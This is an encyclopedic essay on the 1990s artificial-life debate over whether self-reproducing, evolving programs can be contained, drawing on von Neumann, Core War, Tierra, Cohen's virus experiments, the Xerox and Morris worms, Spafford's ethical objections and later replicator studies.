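# Should Self-Reproducing, Evolving Programs Be Contained? The Artificial Life Debate of the 1990s

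## Self-reproducing programs and artificial life around 1990

Artificial life is a research field that studies life by building systems that behave like it, most of them inside computers. It got its name in the late 1980s. Over the next decade some of its researchers bred programs that copied themselves, changed slightly from one copy to the next and competed for room in a computer's memory. Some people spoke of these programs as the ancestors of thinking machines. Biologists, computer security specialists, roboticists and journalists disagreed about how dangerous the experiments were. They also disagreed about containment, which means any arrangement that keeps a self-reproducing program, or its effects, inside the experiment. (Programmers also call this sandboxing.)

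### How a machine can copy itself

A self-reproducing program makes a working copy of itself when it runs. The theory behind such programs is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann started from an apparent paradox. Living things reproduce without becoming simpler each generation, but a machine that builds another machine seems to need to be more complicated than its product, because it must contain both a full description of the product and the equipment to carry that description out. Each generation of machines ought therefore to be simpler than the one before.

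Von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir of floating spare parts and gave it three components. Component A builds any machine whose description it receives. Component B copies any description, much as a tape puncher duplicates a punched tape. Component C controls the sequence. It has A build the described machine, has B copy the description, puts the copy inside the new machine and releases the result. If the combined machine, A + B + C, is given a description of A + B + C, it builds a second A + B + C, inserts a copy of the description and releases a complete duplicate of itself.

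The solution uses the description twice. Component A follows it as instructions, and component B copies it without interpreting it. A description that had to describe itself would never end, because it would need to contain a description of the description, and so on. Von Neumann's description therefore covers only the machinery, and the new machine receives a copy of the description from component B.

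Von Neumann also considered what would happen if the description changed by accident. The damage would usually be fatal. But if the description also covered an extra device F, which the machine builds as a by-product, a change in that part would leave the machinery of reproduction intact, and the offspring would inherit the altered device. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, stresses that von Neumann was after this kind of inheritance. He wanted machines that could take on harder tasks over the generations, and was not interested in plain duplication like that of a growing crystal.

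All this was theoretical. Von Neumann later worked out a detailed version on a grid of squares, each in one of a few states, but a single machine with its description would have filled about 200,000 squares. No computer ran even a simplified version until the 1990s, when Umberto Pesavento described one in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

Copying itself is much easier for a computer program. It is stored in memory as a row of numbers, which the processor can either execute or copy like any other data, so the program needs no separate description of itself.

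Core War, a game from the 1980s, shows that a program can copy itself in a few lines of code. People write the programs, and then two of them fight without human help in a circular memory of 8,000 addresses, taking turns to execute one instruction each. A program loses when it reaches an instruction that the game cannot execute. One simple fighter, four instructions long, writes a zero to every fifth address, and any program that tries to execute one of those zeros stops. Another program, about ten instructions long, only copies itself. It stores the address to read from and the address to write to. It copies one instruction, adds one to both addresses, and repeats until it reaches its own end. It then resets one number that the copying has left at the wrong value and jumps to the new copy, a hundred addresses further on.

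Core War's battles take place in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software with its own instruction set. The real computer's processor cannot execute these instructions without the simulator. Much of the later argument about containment centered on such arrangements.

### Copying errors and scarce memory

Programmers improved Core War programs by hand, and the programs did not evolve. Evolution requires copying errors, which produce variants, and a shortage of some resource, which prevents every variant from surviving.

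A small invented example shows how the two combine. A computer's memory has room for 100 programs, each ten instructions long. Every program copies one instruction per turn, so it finishes a copy every ten turns, and the new copy immediately starts copying itself. When the memory is full, the computer erases programs at random to make room. A copying error then drops one unneeded instruction, producing a variant that finishes a copy every nine turns. In 90 turns, the original type has time for nine doublings and the shorter type has time for ten. Every program is equally likely to be erased, so the shorter type doubles in number relative to the original every 90 turns. Starting from one program in a hundred, it holds more than half the memory after 630 turns and about nine-tenths after 900. These figures assume that the variant gets established, since random erasure could wipe out a lone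 mutant before it made its first copy.

In this example, survival alone determined which programs spread, and nobody told the computer to prefer short ones. Many researchers hoped that this kind of selection would lead to open-ended evolution, which would keep producing new and more complex forms. But selection without a programmed goal does not guarantee that result. In the example, programs stop getting shorter once none has an instruction to spare.

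The example makes evolution look easier than it is, because it assumes the program has an instruction it doesn't need. Ordinary machine code tends to stop working after almost any random change, a property called brittleness. Most errors in a ten-instruction copier would break the copying loop, and the altered program would leave no descendants. Anyone who wanted programs to evolve had to work around this.

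Selection can also produce better survivors without producing anything more elaborate, depending on the rules of the artificial world. Nils Aall Barricelli, who ran the first experiments in artificial evolution on a computer in 1953, had already learned this from trials on graph paper. As *From Idea to Reality* describes them, each square on a strip could hold a number, and a number *n* copied itself into the square *n* places away. When two numbers landed on the same square, a different number replaced them, which served as a mutation. The system had reproduction and inherited variation, but it settled into a stable state. Barricelli complained that his numbers would never become anything more complex than numbers. He got further only after changing the rules so that a number needed another number nearby to copy itself. Groups of numbers that reproduced together then appeared, as did parasites.

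### Viruses, worms and digital organisms

In much of the 1990s argument, people used the word "virus" for anything that copied itself, and this loose usage caused trouble. Here, a computer virus means a self-reproducing program that spreads by inserting itself into other programs. The security researcher Eugene Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, put the typical size at 200 to 4,000 bytes. When someone runs an infected program, the virus runs too and looks for other programs to infect. A worm spreads between computers without a host program. The program that jammed much of the internet in November 1988 was a worm, although Farmer and Belin (1990) call it a virus in *Artificial Life*, an essay on where the field was heading.

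A digital organism is a self-reproducing program that mutates and competes with others for memory and processor time. The best-known examples ran in Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built at the start of the 1990s.

Researchers disagreed about what counted as a virus. Fred Cohen, who gave the first formal definition of a computer virus in 1983, counted any program that could reproduce itself. Spafford objected that this definition would include compilers and text editors, and that it led Cohen to speak of "good viruses", which most specialists considered a contradiction in terms.

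In judging the danger of these programs, the important distinction is between spreading and evolving. Viruses spread through real computers, but Farmer and Belin observed that random changes to a virus's code were almost always destructive. A few viruses had primitive mechanisms for altering themselves, but the rest improved only when a programmer improved them. Digital organisms did evolve, but inside simulated computers built for the purpose.

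### A field and its first two workshops

Christopher Langton of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico organised the first artificial life workshop there. Larry Yaeger of Apple dates it to 21–25 September 1987 in *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM* (1987). About 160 scientists came. The second workshop, held in Santa Fe from 5 to 9 February 1990, was larger. Yaeger (1990) counted about 340 scientists in *Artificial Life II Conference Report*, while the journalist Kevin Kelly (1990) wrote of 200 researchers in *Perpetual Novelty*. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that biologists, physicists, computer scientists and anthropologists attended, hoping to create new forms of life as well as new theories of it.

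Langton justified the field by arguing that biology has only one example of life to study. All known life shares the same chemistry and ancestry, so nobody can tell which of its features are essential and which are accidents of history. Building other examples might help. Titus Brown (1995) reprinted this argument in *Frequently Asked Questions for comp.ai.alife*, a guide for the field's internet discussion group, and added his own view of how artificial life differed from artificial intelligence. He thought artificial intelligence researchers worked from the top down and focused on results, while artificial life researchers worked from the ground up, running simple parts under simple rules and observing how the whole behaved.

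The evolving programs shown in 1990 were very different from one another. David Jefferson of the University of California, Los Angeles, bred simulated ants for a goal he had set, getting through a maze. He scored each ant, kept the best, varied them slightly and ran them again. By Kelly's account, the best of the original random ants got two-thirds of the way, and after 100 generations a well-evolved ant could run the maze perfectly. In a new maze, though, the evolved ants learned more slowly than a fresh random batch.

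Steen Rasmussen of Los Alamos relied on natural selection instead, in a modified form of Core War. In his version, programs could mutate, and each memory address received a small, steady supply of the "resources" that programs needed to run. Farmer and Belin reported that primitive copying organisms emerged from random, though structured, starting conditions. But Yaeger, who heard Rasmussen speak, reported that no self-sustaining organism had ever evolved from a raw mixture of instructions, and that a hand-tailored start produced waves in which different instructions came to dominate.

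### What "robot" and "thinking" meant

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920. Taylor and Dorin recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* that the play's robots are artificial workers made of biochemical material, who rise against their makers and then fight over the written formula for producing more of themselves. Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on robots that could not build others like themselves. He brought to Santa Fe a six-legged walker that weighed 3.6 pounds and was made of model-car parts. He and his colleagues had also built a robot that wandered through offices at night collecting empty soda cans, reaching out its arm when its wheels stopped turning in front of one.

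Evolutionary robotics, the design of robot controllers or bodies by repeated variation and selection, emerged in the early 1990s as a separate line of work. Usually, a computer scores how well each control program in a population steers a real or simulated robot, then fills the next round with altered copies of the best. The experimenter's software does the copying, so a robot described as "evolved" has not reproduced itself. *More Recent Developments*, a survey of self-reproducing machines, notes that most of this research concerns controllers for robots of fixed physical form and has little to do with self-reproduction.

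Farmer and Belin used "artificial organism" both for robots of metal and silicon and for patterns that exist only inside a computer, which made it easy to confuse the two. Kelly used "thinking" just as loosely, for the control of a walking robot's leg, where each motor lifted or stayed put depending on what the other legs were doing. The word fit the self-copying programs even less well. They had perhaps a few dozen instructions, most of them for copying, and did not reason about anything.

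Machine reasoning was still a forecast, and even the optimists' forecasts were modest. At the Santa Fe workshop, John Nagle argued that computers would reach the intelligence of a squirrel by 2000. He equated a squirrel's one-gram brain with a computer running 100 to 1,000 million instructions a second, and extended the trend in computer speed to that level. A neurobiologist in the audience, who studied the retina, told him that the work behind such estimates was shoddy and that processing speed was no measure of intelligence. Kelly reports that Nagle had a plane to catch and that nobody else took up her point.

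### Two questions

People who worried about self-reproducing programs often conflated two separate questions, whether such a program could escape from an experiment and whether its descendants could come to rival people. The 1988 worm had shown that a program needs no intelligence to escape and do damage. Someone might also build a machine that matched people but never copied itself.

Escape is largely an engineering matter that depends on which processors can execute the program's instructions, whether the simulator has flaws, and what the people around it do. Farmer and Belin thought Rasmussen's mutating Core War programs could not escape, because their environment was so specialised that the programs had no way into the computer's operating system. They added that all responsible researchers in artificial life followed such a protocol. They argued from the simulator's design and cited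 no attempt to break it. Their argument also applied only to programs that needed a simulator. They thought it likely that someone would eventually create a virus with a robust capacity to evolve, and such a program would already be loose in ordinary computers.

Whether the descendants of these programs could rival people depends on how far evolution inside a computer can go. Around 1990, Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms that were alive by any reasonable definition to appear within fifty to a hundred years. Some thirty years later, *More Recent Developments* reported that artificial evolution still tended to level off after an early burst of novelty, and that no system had come near the continuing novelty of the living world.

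This second worry is much older than computers. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *The Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler suggested in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper that people were creating their own successors by building machines. Taylor and Dorin describe how he returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he feared that machines were already evolving as parasites on the people who built them.

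## Theoretical arguments about recalling a program that evolves

In the early 1990s, people could only reason from first principles about whether anyone could recall a self-reproducing program that had escaped from an experiment. The viruses in circulation did not evolve, so nobody had experience of hunting a program that did.

The case for danger is that any copies a cleanup misses will multiply, so removal has to outpace copying. If copies also vary and pass on their variations, those that the cleaning software fails to recognise will survive and multiply, so the cleanup itself selects for them.

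The second step holds even for ordinary viruses. Cohen (1987) pointed out in *Computer Viruses* that if a computer keeps running during a cleanup, the virus can reinfect programs the software has just cleaned. He thought removal would probably fail unless the cleaning program spread faster than the virus or the operators interrupted some of the computer's services. A slower method was to cut off one group of users, clean their files and then move on to the next group.

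Thomas Ray, Tierra's creator, supplied the third step. Ray (1995) wrote in *The Virtual Computer* that evolution in real machine code might produce viruses or worms that were "difficult to eradicate" because of their changing "genotypes". A genotype is an organism's inherited instructions, which for a program are its code. Ray therefore wanted such programs to run only on simulated computers. Spafford described the most common kind of anti-virus software, the scanner, which compares the files on a disk with a list of code patterns from known viruses. A simple scanner misses any virus whose pattern is not on the list, so a virus whose code changed could escape it.

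### A worked example

Some invented figures show how much the third step adds. Suppose that 10,000 copies of a program are at large and that they double every hour. Each hour, cleaning software removes 90% of the copies it recognises. The number of copies is then multiplied by 2 × 0.1, or 0.2, every hour. It falls to 2,000, then 400, then 80, and after ten hours the expected number is about 0.001. The outbreak is over. (With hourly doubling, any removal rate above one half would end it eventually.)

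Now suppose that one of the 10,000 copies is a variant that matches nothing on the scanner's list. The software does not remove it, and in the same ten hours it becomes 1,024 copies. Four hours later there are more than 16,000, a larger outbreak than the first. This can happen even if the variant is no faster or more capable than its parent, as long as it still runs and looks different enough to escape the scanner.

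The example is too pessimistic in assuming that nobody updates the list. Suppose analysts need ten hours to find a new variant and add its pattern. The variant then has 1,024 copies, and their number falls as fast as the original's did. The variant's line produces about 2,300 copies in total, which gives an average of 0.23 further variants if one copy in 10,000 is a new variant. Because that average is below one, the succession of variants dies out. If the analysts need thirteen hours, the average rises to about 1.8, and the program can keep ahead of them. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly people respond and how often copying produces a variant that works.

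### Cohen's proof that no program detects every virus

Cohen proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it is a virus. Analysts with such a detector would not need a list. His proof takes only a few lines and also appears in an earlier text, *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984).

Suppose a perfect virus detector, D, exists. Someone writes a program, P, that starts by running D on P's own code. If D classifies P as a virus, P infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D classifies P as not a virus, P infects another program, so it is one. D is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is perfect.

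Cohen used the same argument to show that no program can always determine whether one piece of code is a disguised version of another. If a detector could decide whether two versions of a program were equivalent, each version could run the detector on both. The versions could then act differently if the result was "equivalent" and identically if it was not, making the detector wrong in both cases.

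A program lost from an experiment might still be caught, because the proof shows only that every detector gets some program wrong, not that some program defeats every detector. Cohen noted that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus, and that a suitable virus can get round any particular scheme. But P fools D because someone built P around D, and a random copying error is very unlikely to do the same. An experimenter who has lost a program also has its ancestor on file, which is a good starting point for a search.

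The proof also concerns only detectors that never make a mistake. Spafford observed that a program can trivially identify every infected file by flagging all files. Nobody would use such a program, but more selective versions are practical. An integrity checker records a short code calculated from the contents of each file, recalculates it later and reports any difference. It catches a virus that has altered a file even if nobody has seen that virus before, so an unfamiliar variant loses much of its advantage. However, the files must be clean when the checker first records them, legitimate changes set off false alarms, and a virus may already have spread by the time the checker reports it. The method is also less useful against a worm, which does not need to alter existing programs.

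Containment does not have to depend on detection, because a virus cannot leave a computer that shares nothing with any other. Cohen accepted that isolation gives absolute protection, and rejected it for general use only because people want to benefit from one another's work. That objection is weaker for a single experiment, which can run on its own machine.

### Brittleness and the size objection

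The most common reply to the recall argument was that programs are brittle. Ray himself wrote, a few lines after his warning, that a random change to real machine code was "almost certain to produce a non-functional program", and that this might make the danger moot. Farmer and Belin likewise wrote that conventional programs "are easily broken by small changes" and that spontaneous evolution was difficult.

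In the worked example, every changed copy runs. If only one in a million did, brittleness would protect people far better than any scanner, because the expected number of working variants among the original 10,000 copies would drop from 1 to 0.000001. It would take about ten billion copies to expect one working variant.

The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and neither Ray nor Farmer and Belin gave a measured one. Brittleness was also a safeguard that researchers were trying to remove, though only inside simulated computers. Farmer and Belin wrote that making self-copying patterns robust enough to evolve greater complexity was "probably the central problem in the study of artificial life." Ray quoted the remark and then described an instruction set he had designed for that purpose.

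Brittleness also does not protect against changes that a programmer has planned. By 1994 several widespread viruses were polymorphic, meaning that their code looked different from one copy to the next but did the same thing. Simple pattern matching could not find them, though according to Spafford, scanners with more elaborate checks could find most of them. He did not count such changes as evolution, because the virus's function stayed the same and a person had designed the disguise. That distinction matters less for the recall argument, because a variant needs only a new appearance to escape a scanner. But a designed disguise has a fixed method that analysts can work out and reverse, whereas evolved changes would not be limited in this way.

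Spafford also found it conceivable that someone could program a virus to evolve, but objected that it would be many orders of magnitude larger than most host programs and probably larger than the operating system. He doubted that such a virus could run on enough computers to evolve. He gave no calculation, and his estimate makes sense only if the ability to evolve requires extra code in the virus. If variation comes from copying errors, the virus needs no extra code, and his objection becomes another form of the brittleness argument, because it depends on whether a small program can survive those errors.

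### Later tests: how rare are working programs?

Ray's idea of brittleness was that the proportion of all possible programs that work is "virtually zero" and that a working program survives a negligible proportion of small changes. The second claim does not follow from the first. Working programs could be extremely rare and still lie close together, so that a small change often turns one into another. The recall argument depends on how often working programs survive small changes, not on their rarity, which affects how likely one is to arise by chance.

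*Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) reports an exact count of the shortest self-reproducing programs in Avida, a later system of digital organisms. Avida has 26 instructions, so there are about 209 billion possible programs eight instructions long. An exhaustive search found that 914 of them could reproduce, roughly one in 230 million, and that no shorter program could. Ray's "virtually zero" was therefore about right, even for a language intended for evolution. However, the 914 formed 13 main clusters, so a change to one replicator is more likely to produce another than the overall rarity suggests.

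In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether self-reproducing programs would appear if nobody supplied one. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. The computer repeatedly joined two strings end to end, ran the result as a single program and cut it in half again. The strings used a language called BFF, in which only about ten of the 256 possible byte values do anything. No rule rewarded copying, but self-reproducing strings still took over the memory within 16,000 rounds in 40% of runs.

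They then emulated the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor. Random 16-byte programs again produced replicators. The early ones copied themselves a couple of bytes at a time, and sturdier ones that used the Z80's instruction for copying blocks of memory later displaced them. The instruction set of another real processor, the Intel 8080, produced replicators made of the same two bytes repeated.

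Cohen had dismissed the spontaneous appearance of a virus by comparing it to monkeys at keyboards. The Z80 result shows that real machine code can come to copy itself by chance, provided that a very short program is enough. Longer programs are far less likely to arise this way. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Replicators spread when the team planted them, but none arose from random code in billions of executions. The chance of hitting a particular 25-byte sequence is about one in 10<sup>60</sup>. For a particular sequence of 200 bytes, the low end of Spafford's range for viruses, it is about one in 10<sup>481</sup>. The odds are better if many different sequences can do the same job, as they might, but Cohen still seems right about a virus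 of that size.

A follow-up by Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, revised part of the 2024 account, which had credited interactions between programs with creating most of the replicators. They built a test that identifies a replicator directly, without waiting for it to take over. Among purely random strings, they found about one replicator per 29 million. When strings interacted, as in the original experiment, finding one required testing about five million. Choosing the random bytes so that half were working instructions cut the number to 450,000, with no interaction at all. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, although a replicator could not spread without it. In an accident, too, a program that can copy itself is harmless until it can write over something else.

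### Later tests: how many changes does a working program survive?

The strongest evidence against brittleness comes from a study of ordinary software, *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012). Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random changes to 22 programs and checked whether each altered version still passed the program's tests. On average 36.8% did, and the figure for the most fragile program was 21.2%. The results held for both source code, which people write, and assembly code, which corresponds closely to the processor's instructions. In the worked example, a 36.8% survival rate would give 0.37 working variants among the 10,000 copies, compared with 0.000001 under the brittleness reply.

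That substitution probably exaggerates the danger. Schulte and colleagues deleted, copied or swapped pieces of existing code, which is less disruptive than putting a random value in a random byte. Their programs also did not have to reproduce. Spafford had noted that few viruses contain superfluous code, so a change to a virus is more likely to hit something essential. Still, the experiment shows that the chance of failure depends on the kind of change and the kind of program, and that "almost certain" failure is not a general property of software.

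In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) tested how well self-reproducing 32-byte programs on an emulated Z80 withstood random changes. They replaced one byte with a random one, ran the program and repeated this up to eight times, then checked whether it still made an exact copy of itself. The most robust type used the block-copy instruction and needed only four of its 32 bytes, so a random change misses those bytes seven times out of eight. The least robust type needed all 32 bytes because it copied itself through a long chain of separate instructions.

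In their longer runs, the fragile type appeared first and the robust type then replaced it, even when the programs had nothing to do except copy themselves. Selection had made the programs less brittle without help from the instruction set's designer. The spare bytes also gave the programs room to evolve new abilities. When the experimenters made interaction more likely for programs that could calculate a given formula, some programs evolved to calculate it as well as reproduce, even when the formula included squares and cubes.

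These programs are far smaller than anything Spafford had in mind, which counts against the size objection as a claim about evolving programs in general. But they relied heavily on the emulator that ran them. It set most of the processor's internal values to zero before each run, which happened to be nearly what the copying instruction needed. It also placed another program directly alongside to be overwritten, and redirected out-of-range memory addresses back into range. A virus on an office computer has to find its hosts, get its code executed and avoid crashing the machine. Four bytes cannot do all that, and the longer the essential code, the more often a random change breaks it.

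All of these tests relied on blind changes. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code, rewrite programs for Core War. They noted that most random changes there produce code that does not work, and that a model's prior knowledge can speed up the search by orders of magnitude. A program the model wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7% of human-written opponents on average. The researchers then evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones, repeatedly keeping the better versions and having the model alter them. Together, these programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones, though a typical one beat or tied only 27.9% alone.

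Brittleness gives little protection against informed changes like these. Here software did the work that programmers do when they improve viruses. The setup was still contained, because the model and the selection procedure were outside the game and the evolved programs could run only in Core War's virtual machine. Spafford's size objection also regains some force, since a virus that had to carry a language model would be far larger than an ordinary virus.

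## Programs that spread out of control, and the ethics of experimenting with them

By 1990, several people had lost control of self-reproducing programs they had written. These cases showed how experimenters can lose control of a program, and critics of the artificial life experiments used them in their arguments. None of the programs evolved, so the cases could not show whether an escaped program would adapt faster than people could remove it, as some feared.

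### The worm at Xerox

One early case began as an attempt to put idle computers to use. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, described experiments at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center in California, where a local network linked more than 100 computers. Many of them only ran a memory test at night. Shoch and Hupp wrote programs, which they called worms, that could spread a computation over as many idle machines as it needed.

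Each worm consisted of segments, one per computer, that kept sending messages to one another. When a segment stopped sending messages, the others found an idle machine and copied the program to it. A worm could not take over a computer that was in use. It had to check that a machine was idle, then send it a request to restart with the worm's program. The worms also had no code for writing to a disk, so they could not damage files left in a machine.

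One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few computers to exercise these controls. The next morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. When someone restarted one, it ran the memory test briefly, the worm loaded its program, and the machine crashed again. The worm was still short of a segment, so it went on to the next machine. Nobody could tell which computers were still running segments, and some were behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. They sent a special message over the network that made every segment quit, but about 100 computers around the building had already crashed.

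Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copying error had damaged the program and kept it from starting properly on a new machine. They never confirmed this, and they admitted that they did not fully understand why some worms grew out of control. They did find other causes, such as a temporary break in the middle of the network. The two segments of a two-segment worm would lose contact, and each would start a replacement for the other, so there were two worms when the connection came back. Shoch and Hupp added more error checks and wrote a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a limit. After that the worms ran flawlessly, one of them for more than a month.

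If their suspicion was right, the incident shows that brittleness is a limited safeguard. The broken version left no working descendants, but it still crashed about 100 computers because running segments kept sending it out.

The recall worked because the authors had planned for it and could reach every segment over one network. Bishop (1991), in *An Overview of Computer Viruses in a Research Environment*, described another successful recall, of the game *animal*. The game made a second copy of itself whenever someone played it, and it moved between computers on tapes that users took to new jobs or sites. A later version deleted one copy of the original and made two copies of itself, so it spread faster than the original and replaced it completely. After a set time, each copy of the new version deleted itself when the game ended. This met Cohen's condition for removing a virus, that the cleaning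 program should spread faster than its target, although in this case the target never changed.

### Cohen's experiments

Cohen's experiments tested how fast a virus would spread on shared computers with working security controls. Cohen (1984), in *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, reported that he had the idea on 3 November 1983, finished the first virus after eight hours' work and got the administrators' permission within a week. He put the virus in a new program for displaying file structures and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. He wanted to see how long it would take to gain every user's rights over the system.

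Cohen ran the experiment five times and succeeded in under an hour every time. The runs averaged less than 30 minutes, and the fastest took less than five. The virus worked even on people who knew about the experiment. Cohen had expected it to work, but the speed surprised him.

Nothing escaped during Cohen's experiments. He triggered each infection by hand, kept records of where the virus went, encrypted its code and cleaned the files afterwards. The virus did no damage and only reported back. The experiments are mildly reassuring about containment, at least for a virus with such a cautious author. What they showed about how people use computers is more worrying. In August 1984, Cohen obtained permission to measure how users shared programs, and he found that on two systems a few people did most of the sharing. Administrators tended to try new programs as soon as someone announced them.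 He estimated that once an administrator ran an infected program, the virus could take over the whole system within about a minute.

Another experiment, in July 1984, used a Univac computer with military-style secrecy rules, which prevent people from reading information above their clearance. This time the machine ran nothing but the experiment. The virus spread from a lower security level to a higher one without breaking any rule, because the rules were meant to keep secrets from leaking down, not to keep altered programs from moving up. About ten people watched the demonstration.

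After the first results, the administrators banned all further security experiments on their system. Months of negotiations to use other computers also failed, and Cohen complained that one security officer would not even read his proposals. He argued that such bans stopped only legitimate work, since people who meant harm would ignore them.

His precautions did not include getting users' consent to the experiment. The administrators had agreed to it, but Bishop noted that most users never knew the system was under attack. Those users had agreed only to run a program that displayed files.

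Four years later another researcher, Tom Duff, tried a virus that was not especially infectious. By Bishop's account, he placed 48 infected programs on the busiest machine in a computing center. Within eight days the virus had reached 46 systems and 466 files, including at least one system program on every computer. It spread between machines through ordinary sharing, and Duff did not bypass any security mechanism.

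### The internet worm and the viruses that stayed

On 2 November 1988, a student, Robert Morris, released an internet worm that had no emergency stop. Within hours, it had made several thousand computers unusable. Copies piled up on the same machines until little capacity was left for anything else, though the worm did not delete or alter anyone's files.

Bishop wrote that to recover a machine, staff had to disconnect it from the network, restart it, and change several critical programs so that the worm could not return. Specialists also had to take the worm's code apart, the only way to learn whether it did anything besides spread, and they found that it did not. Bishop thought the affected sites had been extremely lucky, because one or two extra lines of code could have attacked their files. Most sites got rid of the worm within two or three days.

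People disagreed about whether the worm escaped while Morris was testing it or he released it deliberately and badly misjudged how fast it would multiply. In both accounts the failure was his, and neither requires the program to have changed after it began to spread.

The worm was gone in days, partly because it ran on computers with trained staff and a shared network. Viruses on personal computers lasted much longer. Dibbell (1995) followed several of them in *Viruses Are Good for You*, an article in *Wired* magazine. The Jerusalem virus had been circulating for three years when it reached a student in New York in late 1990, inside a pirated copy of a commercial program. Four years later it was still among the most commonly reported viruses in the world. A virus called Den Zuk was still spreading six years after it left Indonesia. Another, called Joshi, had locked computers every 5 January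 for five years until their users typed "Happy Birthday Joshi". These viruses persisted while antivirus companies were spending tens of millions of dollars a year fighting viruses.

Spafford estimated that several hundred of the several thousand known viruses were well established by the early 1990s. He argued that even if people stopped writing new viruses, the old ones would keep spreading for many years because there were so many contaminated machines and archived disks. One forgotten floppy disk could restart an infection. The most serious problem in the recall argument, that any surviving copy can multiply again, therefore applied to real viruses even without evolution.

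Many of these viruses were meant to be harmless but caused trouble anyway. In *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, Vesselin Bontchev described a lawyer with poor eyesight who relied on software to enlarge documents on his screen. His computer caught a relatively mild virus. When the software's maker found out, it refused him all technical support until he had removed the virus and reinstalled its programs from clean originals.

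Spafford added that some damaging viruses had started as harmless experiments that "got away", though he did not name any. This seems to have happened at least once, in 1987, when a research virus got loose in Silicon Valley and eventually infected computers at Hewlett-Packard and Apple.

### Variation without evolution

Wild viruses met some of the conditions for evolution by natural selection. They competed with each other, as when Den Zuk searched for an older virus, Brain, and overwrote it. Some versions also survived better than others because scanners missed them.

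Spafford reported more than a dozen versions of some PC viruses, a few only two or three instructions apart, but attributed them to programmers who had altered the code to avoid detection or do different damage. The one partial exception he knew of was a Macintosh virus, two strains of which could combine into infections unlike either parent, though these usually could not reproduce. The Xerox worm may have suffered a copying error, but that led to no further evolution either.

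The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether an escaped digital organism would adapt to a cleanup. They are good evidence that a program can spread out of control without adapting. Bugs, poor estimates of growth, and people's readiness to run whatever arrived on their computers were enough. The incidents don't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the self-reproducing programs that stayed where their programmers put them.

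### Spafford's comparison with smallpox

Spafford drew on this record to argue against virus experiments on ethical grounds. He issued the first version of his argument as a technical report in June 1990, and the 1994 version compared such experiments to work with "smallpox or anthrax microbes". He wrote that researchers might learn something, but the potential for disaster was too large. Viruses ran without people's knowledge or consent, he argued, and experience had shown that nobody could recall or control them. They might cause losses for years. Even those written to be benign did significant damage through bugs and unexpected interactions with other software.

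He also thought releasing a virus as an experiment was poor science. Such an experiment had no controls and no strong hypothesis, and its subjects had not agreed to take part.

The record supports most of this, although *animal* and the Xerox worm, neither of which was a virus in Spafford's sense, show that people could sometimes recall a self-reproducing program. The comparison with smallpox is weaker because smallpox killed people, while the computer viruses of the time mostly caused losses of time, money and files. Laboratories also kept dangerous microbes under strict precautions, so the comparison is a better argument for containment than for a ban.

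Spafford asked for containment, writing that researchers needed fail-safe methods. One possibility he gave was to build special computing environments, modeled on Core War, so unlike any existing computer that a virus could not function outside them. Another was to study only existing viruses, in known environments. In this respect software is much easier to contain than the comparison with microbiology suggests, because a programmer can invent a machine that exists nowhere else, while smallpox infects the same human body inside and outside the laboratory.

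In another respect, computer viruses are harder to contain than smallpox, because few people can obtain smallpox but anyone with a personal computer could write or copy a virus. Spafford warned that self-reproducing code was easier to write than to control. He feared that talk of viruses as artificial life would attract "the untrained, the careless, and the uncaring", and he objected to contests that rewarded the shortest or the most useful virus.

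He did not object to self-reproduction as such. Compilers and backup programs routinely copy software, and their users know about the copying and control it. He also saw possible value in "liveware", a design by Harold Thimbleby and colleagues for programs that carry information or updates from one computer to another. Liveware announces itself and asks the user's permission before acting.

### Cohen's useful viruses

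Cohen had shown how fast viruses could spread, and he thought this ability might be useful. One of his early suggestions was a virus that saved disk space by compressing the programs it infected. He later suggested a "maintenance virus" that would copy itself around a network and delete temporary files. Dibbell reported an experiment in which such programs randomly varied how they searched for files, and the ones that wasted the least computing power survived. These programs evolved toward a goal that Cohen had set, so their evolution was not open-ended.

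According to *Are There Good Viruses?*, an undated web guide, Cohen offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus and had not paid anyone when the guide was written. The Viterbi engineering school at USC, the university where he wrote his first virus, reported in 2014 that he still believed in benevolent viruses and still gave the maintenance virus as his example.

The most careful test of the idea that a computer virus could be beneficial was done in 1994 by Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg. He had asked members of an internet forum on viruses why they thought a "beneficial" virus was a bad idea. He sorted their answers into twelve objections and checked each proposal for such a virus against the list.

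Several objections were about control. An author cannot predict where a virus will spread, so nobody can test it on every computer it might reach. If it contains a bug, the author has no good way to replace all the copies. The virus also uses other people's memory and processor time, and it modifies their programs without permission, which many countries treat as a crime. Antivirus software would flag it, and people would waste as much time on the false alarm as on a real infection. Even if the virus worked as intended, someone else could use it to carry harmful code.

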